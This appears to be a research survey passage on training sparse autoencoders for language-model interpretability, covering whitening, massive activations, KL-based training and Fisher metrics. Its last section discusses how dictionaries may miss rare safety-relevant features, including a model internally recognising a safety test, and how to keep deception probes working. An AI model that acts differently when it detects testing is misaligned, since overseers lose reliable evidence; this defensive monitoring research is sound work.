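A dictionary can reconstruct data less accurately and still be closer to the true features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained an SAE on synthetic data with known features, but allowed it fewer active features than the data contained. The SAE learned mixtures of correlated features and had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit.

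Whitening can also prevent dead features, whose code entries are zero on every input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traces most dead features to activations whose mean is large relative to their spread. Before training starts, such a mean gives many code entries the same sign on every input. For AlphaFold3, a protein model, subtracting the mean reduced the share of features dead at the start from 98 percent to under 5 percent. In a few layers, mostly of protein and genomic models, some features still died because variance was concentrated in a few directions, and PCA whitening fixed this. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried, so preventing dead features is a weaker reason to whiten language model activations.

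### Massive activations

Some language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models and found that the first principal component accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers. They call all the variance outside this component "content", at every token. If w is the first component's share of the variance, the fractions of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained satisfy

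total = w · (first component) + (1 − w) · content

Their SAEs rebuilt the first component almost perfectly, so the total error was close to (1 − w) times the content error. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the content, so the total error was about 890 times smaller than the content error.

The size of the gap depends on the coordinates. OpenAI's published SAEs for GPT-2 normalize each activation before encoding it. For one such SAE, the content error was 10.9 times the total error in the original coordinates but only 1.03 times in the normalized ones.

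Delisle and Tan propose a bypass that removes the first component before training and adds it back to the reconstruction. They compared it with whitening, allowing each method 64 coefficients per activation. They undid all preprocessing before scoring, so the errors below are in the original coordinates.

| Content left unexplained | Standard SAE | Whitened | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.7% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
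| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1% | 21.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3% | 19.6% | 20.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% | 20.0% | 19.5% |

In Qwen, the whitened SAE had 39 percent less content error than the standard SAE but 2.4 times the total error. The model predicted text better with the whitened SAE's reconstructions (a loss of 2.465, compared with 2.505 for the standard SAE), so content error was the better indicator of prediction quality in this model. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, whitening made predictions slightly worse.

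This comparison comes closer to testing a whitened loss, since Delisle and Tan trained on the whitened activations and undid the transformation only for scoring. But before inverting the variances, they added to each one a constant equal to 0.01 percent of the largest variance. In Qwen, that constant is roughly 300 times the average variance of the other directions. The loss therefore stayed close to Euclidean across most of the space and mainly gave the first component much less weight. This probably explains why whitening and the bypass performed so similarly. Neither experiment shows what a fully whitened loss would do.

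Removing one dominant direction also doesn't seem to explain the gains in sparse probing. With 20 features per probe, the bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model, although the tasks differed from SAEBench's.

### Matching features by cosine

Delisle and Tan tested whether features recur by training SAEs from different random starts. They counted a feature as shared if its column had a cosine of at least 0.7 with some column of the other SAE. They ranked features by how much setting each one to zero worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run.

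Their explanation depends on column lengths. An SAE can rebuild a large first component, say (12, 0), with the single column (1, 0) and a code of 12. It can also use (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with codes of 10 each, since the second coordinates cancel. Top-K training does not favor either solution, so different runs find different ones. A penalty on the codes favors the aligned column, because its code is 12 and the other two codes total 20. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty in GPT-2, the shared fraction of the top 50 rose from 6 to 95 percent with almost no change in reconstruction. But partly aligned columns still made up 73 percent of the top 50, so the penalty did more to make these columns consistent between runs than to replace them.

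The aligned column has an advantage because the penalty uses Euclidean lengths. If the penalty instead used lengths under G, with G = diag(1, 0.01), the two solutions would have nearly equal penalties, 12 and 12.1.

The bypass raised the shared fraction of the top 50 features to between 73 and 99.5 percent in the affected models. The shared fraction of the whole dictionary stayed between 44 and 68 percent, so massive activations explain the instability of the top-ranked features but not of features in general.

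The 0.7 threshold is far above what unrelated directions produce by chance in thousands of dimensions, but whether two directions pass it still depends on G. The two displacements in the earlier whitening example would count as one feature under the Euclidean product but not under the inverse covariance. Researchers can avoid choosing an inner product by checking whether two features are active on the same inputs, because a compensated change of coordinates leaves the codes unchanged.

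### Training on the model's output

SAE researchers commonly test reconstructions by feeding them back into the model and measuring the change in its predictions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that, at a fixed sparsity, squared error and the KL divergence of the predictions follow a power law as the dictionary grows. Squared error is therefore a good guide to the effect on predictions when only the dictionary's size changes. The relation can fail to hold in other cases, such as when k is changed after training.

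In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained sparse dictionaries directly on the KL divergence. They tested this on the residual stream midway through GPT-2 Small.

| SAE's training loss, plus a sparsity penalty | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
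| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and squared error at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on the output more than halved the number of active features needed for the same effect on predictions. For small errors, the output loss is approximately a squared error measured with the pullback Fisher metric G. The sparsity penalty still depends on the Euclidean product because the dictionary's columns have Euclidean length 1.

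G is close to zero in most directions, so the KL loss hardly restricts errors there. This may be why the SAE trained on KL divergence alone produced much larger errors at later layers even though its predictions were good. Braun and colleagues added the squared errors at later layers to the loss to keep the model's computation closer to normal. A simpler option is to combine the KL divergence with squared error at the SAE's own layer. For small errors, this has the same form as damping G with the identity. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) does this in a short fine-tuning stage after ordinary training, and reports slightly larger gains than full end-to-end training with much less compute.

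The weak restriction also makes a comparison of cosines harder to interpret. Braun and colleagues found that each feature's cosine with its nearest neighbor in the dictionary was 0.166 lower on average with the KL loss than with squared error. They interpret this as less feature splitting, in which several similar features share one concept. But columns trained on KL divergence could also move apart along directions that don't affect the output, which would lower Euclidean cosines without separating any concepts. With the extra terms at later layers, the difference was only 0.04. Comparing the columns under G would help distinguish the two explanations.

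*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) changes how a Top-K SAE selects features. Its gradient SAEs use the gradient of the output as well as activation size, so a feature with a small activation can be selected if it strongly affects the output. At a given sparsity, gradient SAEs' reconstructions preserved the model's behavior better than those of standard SAEs.

Researchers can use the Fisher metric to measure the features of an existing dictionary. Picozzi ran 303 ablations on Pythia-410M, each setting one SAE feature to zero. The Fisher length of the removed contribution ranked the resulting changes in prediction almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.997. Activation size, which is the Euclidean length of the contribution if the dictionary's columns have length 1, also ranked them fairly well, with a correlation of 0.896.

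### Faster learning of rare features

In Picozzi's main result on dictionary learning, the SAE minimizes squared error rather than an output-weighted loss, but each decoder update is multiplied by the inverse of the average of ffᵀ, with a little damping. The average measures how strongly features are active and how often they are active together, so it is an inner product on codes, not on activations. Its inverse enlarges the updates to rarely active decoder columns, which are normally small.

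Picozzi planted known features in real activations from Pythia-410M and matched them to the learned columns. The average absolute cosine rose from 0.167 to 0.480, and the share of features in use rose from 22 to 62 percent. The improvement appeared in all three pairs of runs, though only at one strength of planted signal. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses Fisher preconditioning to offset the slow learning of rare features, and reports better detection of them on synthetic data. Its Fisher metric comes from the probabilistic model behind the dictionary, not from a language model's predictions. Both results suggest that dictionaries sometimes miss rare features because optimization fails, which changing the loss might not fix.

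### The local interaction basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) build a basis using both the variance of activations and their effect on later layers. They work backward from the last layer. At each layer, they whiten the activations, dropping directions with almost no variance, and compute the derivatives of the next layer's features over the whole dataset. They then rotate to the principal directions of those derivatives, drop the ones with almost no effect, and rescale the rest by the size of their effect.

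The resulting axes are uncorrelated in the data and orthogonal under the metric pulled back from the next layer and averaged over the dataset. Whitening helps determine the axes, but the final lengths depend only on the pulled-back metric, because the rescaling cancels the stretch from whitening.

The method isolated features relevant to the computation in a small transformer trained on modular addition and in a CIFAR-10 image classifier. In GPT-2 Small and a smaller language model, the features were no easier to interpret than principal components, and most still interacted with many others. The language-model results are weak evidence against the metric itself, because the method allows at most one feature per dimension. If language models rely on superposition, no basis with that limit could separate their concepts.

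### Features that rarely affect the next token

With output weighting, an SAE could fail to learn some features that matter for safety. The average loss from omitting a feature is the share of tokens on which it is active, multiplied by the loss on those tokens, and changing G affects only the second factor. Suppose a feature that triggers a dangerous action is active on one token in a million, and omitting it changes the prediction there by a KL divergence of 5, for an average loss of 0.000005. Omitting a punctuation feature that is active on 1 percent of tokens and changes the prediction by 0.01 adds 20 times as much loss, so an SAE with limited capacity would keep the punctuation feature.

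The risk is greater for features that are often active but have no visible effect on the training text. A model might represent that a conversation is a safety test without this changing its next word. Training on squared error favors keeping such a feature if its variance is large, but training on the KL loss does not. Braun and colleagues, who define functional importance by behavior on the training distribution, found a direction of low importance that the squared-error SAE represented faithfully but the SAE trained with later-layer terms did not. Their loss can include effects on later tokens of the same passage, but not actions the model would take only in other settings.

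Ordinary SAEs aren't a safe alternative, because squared error gives little weight to features with small activations, even when they strongly affect the output. Training on text in which the dangerous behavior occurs would help with either loss, because the relevant features would then appear more often.

Developers can also protect particular readouts. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two reconstructions with equal squared error and sparsity can preserve different readouts. The paper's SAE adds to the squared error a penalty for disagreement between the predictions of linear probes fitted to the original activations and those of probes fitted to the reconstructions. On synthetic data, giving extra weight to a chosen family of weak signals reduced disagreement on those signals by 25 percent, with no observed loss of reconstruction quality. In GPT-2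 Small, a version that weighted all targets equally reduced average disagreement by about 11 percent but did worse on the name-completion task. No one has tested the targeted version on signals such as deception, and it requires developers to know in advance which signals to protect.

Developers can check any dictionary with less work by applying an existing safety probe to both the original activations and their reconstructions. If the probe detects the behavior much less accurately from the reconstructions, the SAE has lost information the probe uses, even if the squared error is small.
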